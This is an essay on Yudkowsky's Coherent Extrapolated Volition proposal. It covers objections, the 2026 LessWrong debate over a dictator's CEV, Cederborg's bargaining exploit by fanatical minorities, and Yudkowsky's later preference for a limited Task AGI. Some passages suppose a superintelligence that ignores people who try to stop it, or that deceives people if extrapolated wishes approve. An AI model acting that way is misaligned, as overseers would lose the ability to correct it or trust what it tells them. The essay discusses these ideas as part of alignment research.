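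One commenter objected that the second Hitler makes a mistake. If he hates Jews because he thinks they cause harm, making that hatred a permanent goal can only get in the way of what he really cares about. This objection works if the hatred rests on a false belief, but he may also simply enjoy feeling superior. Another commenter pointed out that the 2004 essay already covers the case with its concept of spread. The AI is supposed to consider every way Hitler might develop, so the wide range of outcomes reduces his influence, and the path that comes first doesn't settle the decision. I think this is the better reply, though the essay doesn't explain how to weigh the paths against one another, as the commenter admitted.

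### When wishes don't fit together

Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to remove much of the disagreement between people. Some of it comes from different guesses about facts, poor reasoning, or impulses that would matter less in the people we wish we were. He also thought that benevolence has a mathematical advantage over hatred. The wishes of Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis cancel out, but those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who love everyone, add up "like the photons in a laser".

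The comparison is ingenious, but it covers only hatreds that point in opposite directions. If most of the world hated the same small minority, their hatred would add up too. Only the rest of the extrapolation, such as people learning that the minority had done nothing wrong, would remove it.

If the first attempt found no coherence, Yudkowsky would let the AI adjust how far it extrapolated people and which of two orders it evaluated their wishes in. It could search only a small range and would have to stop at the first acceptable result. If that also failed, it should give up.

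Incoherence can also arise within a single person. The mathematician Olle Häggström has described a sequence of futures, each apparently better than the one before, that ends in an absurd one. Someone who accepts every step but still prefers the first future to the last has preferences that no ranking can capture. Learning more may not help, since they may already understand every step.

Arbital discusses an everyday version of the problem, in which someone prefers onions to pineapple on their pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Experiments in behavioural economics have found such circular preferences, which can arise when each pair of options draws attention to a different quality. A helpful friend would still feed this person. The friend could offer all three toppings at once, give them the one they would enjoy most, or explain the circle and ask what they want done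 about it. The friend could also let them choose and just make sure the pizza isn't poisoned.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that an AI can't help a person whose preferences are inconsistent. It is less useful for Häggström's sequence. It hardly matters if the four ways of helping lead to different pizza toppings, but if they lead to different futures for a species, choosing between them is the original problem again. The AI could decline to move humanity along the sequence at all, but each step looks like an improvement, so at every point it would be withholding something people want.

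Arbital says the AI should leave alone whatever people don't agree on. If the AI finds no agreement on anything, even on not being turned into paperclips, it says the designers have probably chosen a silly definition of what people want. That inference is fair for paperclips, but as a general policy it makes CEV hard to refute, because any failure can be blamed on the definition instead of the idea. Arbital warns of a related danger in trying a dozen definitions, because the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

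An AI that acted only where people's wishes agree might still have a lot to do. Almost everyone would want it to prevent extinction, cure diseases and feed the starving, which is close to the emergency first aid that Yudkowsky had in mind.

Even a widely shared aim can require controversial means. To stop anyone building a paperclip maximiser, the AI would have to control who may build powerful machines, and people who agree about the danger may still dispute those controls. Staying out of a disputed question also affects the outcome. If people can't agree on who may use the resources of other star systems, or whether someone may create a million copies of themselves, an AI that does nothing leaves the decision to whoever acts fastest and with the fewest scruples. The rule that the AI should act only where people's wishes agree is a sound protection against an AI that invents agreement, but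 it doesn't settle many of the questions on which people would want a superintelligence's help.

### What would a dictator want?

Even if people's idealised wishes agreed, they might agree on something terrible, as in Yudkowsky's case of the selfish majority. In 2026, writers on LessWrong argued about a simpler version of this fear, in which the AI extrapolates the wishes of only one person, a dictator. Both sides called this the dictator's CEV, although "coherent" refers mainly to combining the wishes of many people.

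Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in April 2026 that *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*. He imagined Putin with everything he wanted, no need to hang on to power, and the ability to learn any fact and make himself wiser. He claimed that nearly any human, after reflection, would create a world full of flourishing people, and that this would be far better than an empty universe. By contrast, he expected most animals and current AI systems to end up with values very distant from ours.

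One reason he gave was that people reach the top of an autocracy mainly through competence, and he put Putin at only about the 90th percentile for evil. Another was that much of what dictators do, such as crushing rivals and paying off cronies, serves to keep them in power, so a secure Putin would have little reason to continue. He added that Putin has friends, loved ones and a sense of beauty, like other people.

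Habryka considered how such a future could still contain terrible suffering. He doubted it would be a by-product, as in factory farming, because a perfectly efficient source of meat would be a mass of muscle and fat with no mind. Revenge worried him more, but he thought it would be limited. A ruler who hated Bob might torture him forever, but would need very unusual beliefs to create trillions of copies of Bob and torture them too.

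Habryka was arguing against people who want the United States to race ahead in AI because they fear a Chinese system aligned with Xi Jinping's values. He thought it much better for some human to win than for no human to, so he considered that fear a poor reason to accept a higher risk of losing control of AI altogether. He still wanted many people represented in any real extrapolation, and he opposed rewarding whoever raced fastest.

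Thane Ruthenis replied in the comments that he would prefer extinction to Putin controlling such an AI. He argued that many people enjoy terrorising others and want more than obedience or admiration. A religious zealot may start out wanting sinners to burn in hell because God commands it, but could come to see their burning as part of a just world, and might still see it that way after learning that there is no God. Habryka answered that people generally want true beliefs and that few would keep such a commitment once they knew everything. He put the chance that Putin actively wants others to suffer at about 3%, and was more than 90% confident that Putin's extrapolated wishes would turn out well.

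Ruthenis also questioned whether a selfish ruler would bother to create a vast civilisation. Such a ruler might store most of the universe's resources to prolong their own life and keep only a small court, whose members would live and die at the ruler's whim. Habryka's argument about revenge assumes a little cruelty alongside an enormous amount of happiness, but in a small selfish world the cruelty could be as large as everything else. Habryka replied that nearly everyone wants children who go on to have children, which would eventually fill the cosmos, but this assumes the ruler would let them leave.

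Another commenter thought Habryka had made hatred too rational. Someone obsessed with Bob may find that no amount of Bob's pain is enough, and start making copies of him because there is nothing else left to do to him. Habryka called this a dysfunctional loop that reflection would probably break. The commenter answered that the hater would foresee that reflection would end Bob's pain, and would steer the process to prevent that. This is the Hitler problem again, because a person who controls their own extrapolation can protect what it should correct.

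Some of the disagreement was about ethics, so facts about Putin's psychology would not settle it. Several commenters held that eternal torture for even a few people would outweigh any amount of happiness elsewhere. Habryka compared this to refusing a wonderful life because it included a tenth of a second of torture every ten thousand years. His opponent replied that the comparison assumes good and bad can be added up across moments and across people, which was the point in dispute.

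Habryka's case is weakest when applied to realistic scenarios. Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, doubted that Putin would reflect on his values at all, since people dislike advice that implies they are bad. Habryka thought that anyone with centuries to live would eventually choose to become wiser, but others pointed out that Putin could become more intelligent without questioning his aims. Habryka conceded that most worlds where Putin gained control would go much less sensibly than his scenario, and that his argument didn't apply to those worlds. But people who fear a Chinese or Russian victory have those worlds in mind.

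*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* rejects Habryka's view that such people are rare. It estimates that 5% to 50% of people are "CEV-monsters", who would hurt others for its own sake even when they had nothing left to fear. It says others would destroy what we value without being cruel, such as someone who believes that death gives life meaning and makes everyone mortal, or an environmental fanatic who decides that intelligence itself is the problem. It also argues that monsters are probably especially common among the powerful, because kind people pass up chances to advance by hurting someone.

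Commenters thought the estimate too high. One estimated that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy, and perhaps 10% of those likely to seize supreme power. Another pointed out that the original estimate combines people who would punish a few enemies with people who would create suffering on a cosmic scale, and put the second group below 5%. A third questioned the link between cruelty and success, arguing that baseball players have to run, but a love of running doesn't make someone a great baseball player. All these figures are guesses, and Habryka suggested a survey to test part of the question.

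Even the low guesses make a strong case for extrapolating more than one person, because a 5% chance of a monster is a terrible risk if one person decides everything. In a group, as the May post notes, kind people would want good things for everybody, and merely selfish people wouldn't object as long as they were left alone. Arbital argues similarly that a few people who strongly oppose hurting animals should prevail, because hardly anyone would gain much from hurting them. This protects the weak from people who are indifferent to them, but whether it also protects them from a minority who badly want to do harm depends on how the extrapolated people bargain.

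### Objections to asking the question

Bill Hibbard's 2005 critique opened with a political objection. Hibbard thought a small institute was unlikely to build a superintelligence before Google, IBM or the US Department of Defense. If it did, he expected the government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison if they continued. He cited George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, whom he said the government treated this way after Davida tried to patent an encryption device in 1977. The objection doesn't count against CEV as an ideal, but a goal that everyone could accept is of little use if the people who control the superintelligence don't need others to accept it.

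Hibbard also complained that CEV computes a "final" answer, when history suggests that human progress has no end point. He wanted an AI that keeps interacting with people and learns what makes them happy over the long term. His complaint is only partly fair, because Yudkowsky's initial dynamic can replace itself, and Yudkowsky hoped people would eventually take over by direct vote. Hibbard's alternative also needs a formula for combining everyone's happiness, so it faces the same problem of weighing one person against another.

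In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and colleagues challenged the more basic assumption that people share a hidden common goal. In their account, people mostly act on a sense of what is appropriate for someone like them in a situation like this one. The standards vary between communities and settings, and people maintain them by rewarding and punishing one another. Societies hold together because their members have workable rules for living with disagreement. On this view, there is no underlying common goal for an AI to find.

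Part of this is not a problem for CEV, because CEV needs only some overlap between people's wishes, not a single shared purpose. It also extrapolates people together, so it doesn't have to leave out their social lives. But if people's values depend on particular settings, it is unclear what remains of those values when the AI imagines people with vastly more knowledge in a society that has never existed. The result might reflect what people would want in that imaginary society and very little of what they want in this one.

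Yudkowsky thought the AI would harm people by arguing with them or even displaying its reasoning, since they should develop their own philosophies. He wanted a CEV that would "shut up and help". Silence isn't deception, but nothing in the definition forbids deception if humanity's extrapolated wishes approve of it. A defender can reply that people who knew more and thought better would rarely want an AI to lie to them. The defender can't say "never", because Yudkowsky refused to write any fixed rights into the initial dynamic. If the AI did deceive them, people living under it would have no way to tell whether it was doing so for reasons they would one day endorse or because its makers had got the extrapolation wrong.

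## How the proposal was revised, and whether Yudkowsky disavowed it

Some readers believe that Yudkowsky abandoned CEV almost as soon as he published it, a belief that goes back to the 2004 essay itself. Two days after writing it, Yudkowsky added a passage admitting that he had been "conflating the two purposes" of CEV, as an initial dynamic and as a lasting way to live. "This essay is already obsolete!" he wrote, and complained that everything he had tried to write in three years no longer matched his thinking by the time he published it.

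Yudkowsky withdrew a fairly narrow part of the proposal, mainly the place of his weighing rules in the initial dynamic. He left the older text in place to show that he was still working on the problem, and said that for all he knew he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005. In the introduction he had joked that the essay would stay current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight. He corrected this to two days, but added that the text "isn't too far from the mark". He also revisited at least one of his arguments, the one from moral growth, and noted that it applied to the initial dynamic as well as to the lasting arrangement he had written it for.

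He didn't scrap CEV in 2005. He was still designing vetoes for it in 2010, and he later wrote the longer account on Arbital.

### From "obsolete" to "disavowed"

LessWrong's old wiki article on CEV stated that Yudkowsky "considered CEV obsolete almost immediately after its publication in 2004". He had used the word "obsolete" about the essay, but the article applied it to the idea. The article was right that he had confused two things, but it called them "definitions" of CEV, where he had written "purposes". Confusing two definitions would mean that he didn't know what he was proposing. He did know, but he had given the proposal two purposes with different requirements.

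The sentence caused an argument in 2026, in the comments on *What Values May an AI Learn*, which Towards Keeperhood (2026) published on LessWrong on 2 January as part of an introductory series on AI alignment. One commenter wrote that any mention of CEV should note that its creator had almost immediately disavowed it, and that nobody really defended it. Another replied that Yudkowsky had not disavowed it and that many people would defend it. The second commenter guessed that the first had misread Yudkowsky's later advice against giving CEV to a first superintelligence.

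That guess was wrong, since the rumour came from 2004. LessWrong had two wiki pages on CEV, and someone soon found the "obsolete" sentence on one of them. A participant then quoted the passage's opening paragraph from the essay, but couldn't see where the remark about conflating two definitions came from. Yudkowsky himself admits to this a few paragraphs further down.

The critic remembered a real sentence but drew too much from it. CEV's defenders were right about Yudkowsky's general position, but they doubted the one part of the wiki's account that was nearly accurate. The critic withdrew the word "disavowed" but still objected that extrapolating people in different directions gives different answers. Oliver Habryka last edited the wiki article on 17 April 2026, a few hours before he published his post on Putin, and that version no longer includes the sentence about Yudkowsky considering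 CEV obsolete.

### A goal for the second AI

Yudkowsky changed his mind about when to use CEV. In 2004 he wanted the initial dynamic of the first safe superintelligence to implement it. On Arbital he still calls it the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence, but only for people who are extremely confident that they can give an AI a very complicated goal. He suggests it as a target for a project's second AI and says the first should be a Task AGI, which carries out limited tasks for its operators and doesn't pursue an open-ended goal of its own.

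He gives three reasons. An AI that pursues an open-ended mission by itself is harder to make safe than one that does a limited job. CEV is also an odd goal because it refers to itself. And its terms, such as "know more", are too complicated for anyone to write directly into a program. The designers might first need to build an AI that does what they know they mean, and then tell it to carry out CEV. But "do what I know I mean" is itself too complicated to write down, so they would have to build an AI that could learn it. CEV would then depend on two other systems working.

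Yudkowsky would accept CEV as a first target only if it turned out to be simpler than it looks and humanity had an unusually long time to prepare. If human-level AI was twenty years away or less, he thought it wiser to have a Task AGI perform one fairly simple act that removed the immediate danger. CEV would then be what everyone could agree to do next.

By 2022 Yudkowsky was more pessimistic. He described two basic approaches to alignment. One is to build an AI that wants exactly what extrapolated humanity wants and can safely ignore anyone who tries to stop it. The other is to build an AI that doesn't want this but still lets people correct it. He thought the first was out of reach on a first try, since nobody could write the goal by hand or teach it to the AI. He thought the second was slightly less hopeless, but expected it to fail too. He also warned against blurring the two, because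 it lets people switch between them whenever they meet a difficulty.

In another remark, quoted by a commenter under *What Values May an AI Learn*, he compared CEV with "strawberry alignment", his name for getting an AI to do something limited but technically very hard, such as making two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, without wrecking anything else. He expected people to fail even at this, and called CEV a "luxury" target. In a 2023 note on Arbital he went further, writing that CEV probably wasn't a good thing for humans of ordinary intelligence to attempt at all, even with a long time to think about it.

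These revisions don't change Yudkowsky's view of what a good outcome would be, but they make CEV's practical value depend on the operators of a successful Task AGI keeping a promise to build a second AI that gives away most of their power. That power might be greater than anyone in history has had. Yudkowsky suggests setting up commitments or checks in advance to hold the operators to this, but he doesn't describe any. Hibbard's earlier worry about governments seizing the project applies more strongly to this plan, because for a time the AI would simply do what its operators told it.

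### Whose wishes go in

A promise of this kind has to specify whose wishes the second AI will extrapolate. Yudkowsky chooses everyone alive, and on Arbital he argues against choosing a larger or smaller group.

Yudkowsky's first two reasons for leaving out animals were that humans could add them later and that animals' extrapolated wishes might be horrible. He noticed that the same reasons would allow the people building the AI to leave out the rest of humanity. The builders' extrapolated selves would decide to include everyone if that were right, and other people's extrapolated wishes might be horrible too. He therefore needed a reason to exclude animals that didn't also apply to other people.

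The reason he found is political. Living people can support the project, allow it to go ahead, or get angry at a small group that seems to be taking over the world, while animals can't. "Everyone alive" is also a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without much discussion because it stands out. He treats the dead the same way as animals, though their wishes would be much less strange than an animal's and some of them, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, contributed to the project. The physicist Leo Szilard can't object if the programmers leave him out at the start, and the AI can still include him if most extrapolated people think that's fair. Yudkowsky leaves out intelligent aliens partly because many of them might have wishes as foreign to us as a parasitic wasp's.

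Yudkowsky includes young children, uncontacted tribes and cryonics patients, although they can't withdraw their support either. He says that ignoring powerless living people would be more of a "jerk" thing to do than ignoring the dead, that they will be present in the future, that their relatives might take offence, and that including them keeps the boundary simple. Some of these reasons are moral, and they don't apply only to humans, since animals will be present in the future too. If a baby belongs in the extrapolation base despite having no political power, a chimpanzee's lack of power can't be the whole reason for leaving it out.

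In December 2023, Adrià Moret argued for a "sentientist" version of CEV, which would take the wishes of sentient non-humans into account from the start. Leaving that choice to extrapolated humans is risky because the non-humans have no other protection if those humans turn out not to care about them. Yudkowsky's answer is that if extrapolated humans wouldn't care about them, including them wasn't right after all. This will satisfy only people who already accept his theory that "right" refers to what humans would conclude after extrapolation.

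Even people who agree on whom to include may disagree about how much each person should count. The Arbital commenter who doubted that equal weight would prevent conflict gave the example of someone who becomes dictator of the world tomorrow and doesn't want to be a jerk about it. The dictator could divide everything equally or leave everyone with what they have, and people could fairly object to either. The commenter thought a superintelligence would create so much wealth that shares would hardly matter to people who only want happy, normal lives. But many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and these wishes compete for the same resources, however plentiful those are. Someone replied with a pointer to two new sections on the page, about selfish majorities and about whom to include, but doubted that they would satisfy the commenter. The sections mostly explain why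 everyone should be included, with little on why everyone should have an equal share.

Equal shares also reward people for copying themselves, if the technology to copy minds arrives before the extrapolation. Wei Dai raised this problem in 2010. In a world of eight billion people, a man who made eight billion copies of himself would control half the shares. The programmers could count only people alive on a certain date, but anyone who knew the date could start copying before it. They could count all the copies as one person, but copies that live apart for long enough become different people, and somebody has to decide when. Yudkowsky had objected to extrapolating people individually because programmers would have to define an individual. They would still have to do so if they extrapolated people together and gave each individual an equal share.

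### How one per cent could take the future

The most damaging criticism of any particular version of CEV came from Thomas Cederborg in August 2023. It concerns the "parliamentary model", which Nick Bostrom proposed for people who are unsure which ethical theory is correct. Yudkowsky uses the model on Arbital to combine different people's wishes. Delegates bargain, and each can use most of its limited influence on the questions it cares about most, so a few committed vegans could protect animals from a majority that doesn't much care.

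Bargainers need to know what will happen if they fail to agree. In Bostrom's original proposal, a randomly chosen delegate then becomes dictator. Cederborg pointed out that this rule, though it sounds fair, gives enormous power to anyone who sincerely wants other people to suffer.

Yudkowsky's note of 2023 contains a simple version. Suppose that 1% of people want to create hell for everyone but themselves, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Give an empty universe a value of 0, heaven 1 and hell −100. Assume also that the other 99% have similar enough ideas of heaven to be content with any of their own number as dictator. If the talks fail, the outcome is worth this much to them on average:

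(0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × −100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

This is slightly worse than nothing, so the 99% would do better to let the 1% have every resource in the universe in exchange for agreeing not to hurt them. Refusing to give in to threats wouldn't help, because the fanatics would create hell if they won the draw, whether or not anyone had bargained with them.

The result doesn't depend on the fanatics being exactly 1% of the population. If their share is *p* and hell is *h* times as bad as heaven is good, failure is worse than nothing for everyone else whenever *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *h*), which is just under 1% when *h* is 100. Even if the fanatics are only half a per cent, failure is worth 0.995 − 0.5 = 0.495 to the others, so they would give up about half of the future to avoid it, if its value to them is proportional to the share they keep. The fanatics might have to settle for less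 than these figures, because they have only a small chance of getting their way if the talks fail.

Cederborg's own fanatics are harder to bargain with. They believe that heretics deserve punishment and that an AI that lets them escape it is unethical, so they would give up the worst hell only in exchange for a milder one. One critic replied that there must be a limit to how bad an outcome can be for a person, so the milder hell might be nearly as bad as the worst and the heretics would gain little by agreeing to it. Cederborg answered that a superintelligence trying to horrify someone could always think of something far worse than that person could imagine. The critic also suggested letting people remove all knowledge of themselves from the fanatics' minds. Cederborg thought this would fail because the fanatics want heretics punished whoever they are.

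In another of his examples, which doesn't depend on an extreme hell, Steve wants everyone else punished but will drop the demand in return for extra resources. The more he wants to hurt people, the more resources they will give him to drop it, so the procedure rewards him for his hatred.

This complicates the vegan example. Cederborg imagined two animal rights activists. Todd wants animals not to suffer. Jeff says the same, but he really wants people to have the correct morality, and when he learns that many would go on eating meat even after reflection, he wants them punished. Jeff would have far more bargaining power than Todd. A procedure that gives weight to strong feelings therefore strengthens minorities who want to cause harm as well as protecting those who want to prevent it.

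Yudkowsky agreed that Cederborg had given more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the starting point. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably notice such a flaw, "potentially including Eliezer", wasn't smart enough to implement CEV. His concession applies to only one method of combining wishes. In the 2004 essay, the AI weighs wishes without any bargaining, and strong opposition to hell from 99% of humanity would easily prevent it. But Yudkowsky never turned those rules into a formula, and the parliament was meant to supply some of the missing detail.

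It isn't obvious what to use instead. The designers could decide that nothing happens if the talks fail, which would remove the random chance of hell. But if every delegate had to agree, a fanatic who would prefer an empty universe to one with unpunished heretics could veto everything. Letting a majority overrule him would also let it overrule harmless minorities. The three-stage check might catch a hellish result, but that would mean relying on a second procedure to fix the first.

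By 2025 Cederborg had extended his criticism to every AI that does what a group wants, including all versions of CEV. Such an AI adopts preferences about each individual, who has no special say in which ones it adopts. Cederborg thinks this could make the AI worse for that person than extinction. He proposed counting a preference about a person only if it shows concern for that person's well-being or if that person would approve of counting it.

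This rule would stop the fanatics, and it makes clear what many people find frightening about CEV. But it is hard to decide which preferences are about Steve. If Steve wants to hurt Fred, Fred's wish to have Steve restrained is about both of them, and Steve won't approve of it. The rule also gives each person a fixed right that humanity's extrapolated wishes can't remove. Christian Rovner asked for such a right, and Yudkowsky refused in 2004. Cederborg's examples make that refusal look more dangerous than it did then, because they show how a tiny minority could do what Rovner feared from a majority.

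### What people mean by CEV now

Few people who use the term "CEV" today are proposing to build the system described in the 2004 essay. In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka used it to mean one person's idealised wishes. According to LessWrong's current wiki article, people often use it this way, separately from any plan to build an AI. Others use it to mean a good long-run outcome that people could agree on before knowing the details. The commenter who denied that Yudkowsky had disavowed CEV valued it mainly as a starting point for sharing the benefits of AI fairly.

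Towards Keeperhood treats CEV as a placeholder for whatever indirect goal turns out to be right. In its two-step version, the AI first extrapolates one person in several ways and keeps what the results have in common, then does the same across many people. The first step partly answers the complaint that different methods of extrapolation give different results. It also leaves the AI less to act on, since a wish has to appear in the results of every method before the AI compares it with other people's. The post leaves open how to reconcile conflicting results, and agrees that nobody should aim an AI at CEV at present.

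Roger Dearnaley's *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (2025) still treats CEV as the long-standing proposal for what "human values" means, and offers an alternative to it. The critic in the January exchange preferred to drop the term and call the goal "human values", because that makes it more obvious how much remains unsolved. The critic expected developers to build AI that follows instructions, which is easier to make and sell, and preferred a "long reflection", in which people work out what they want over a long period and keep more of the power themselves.
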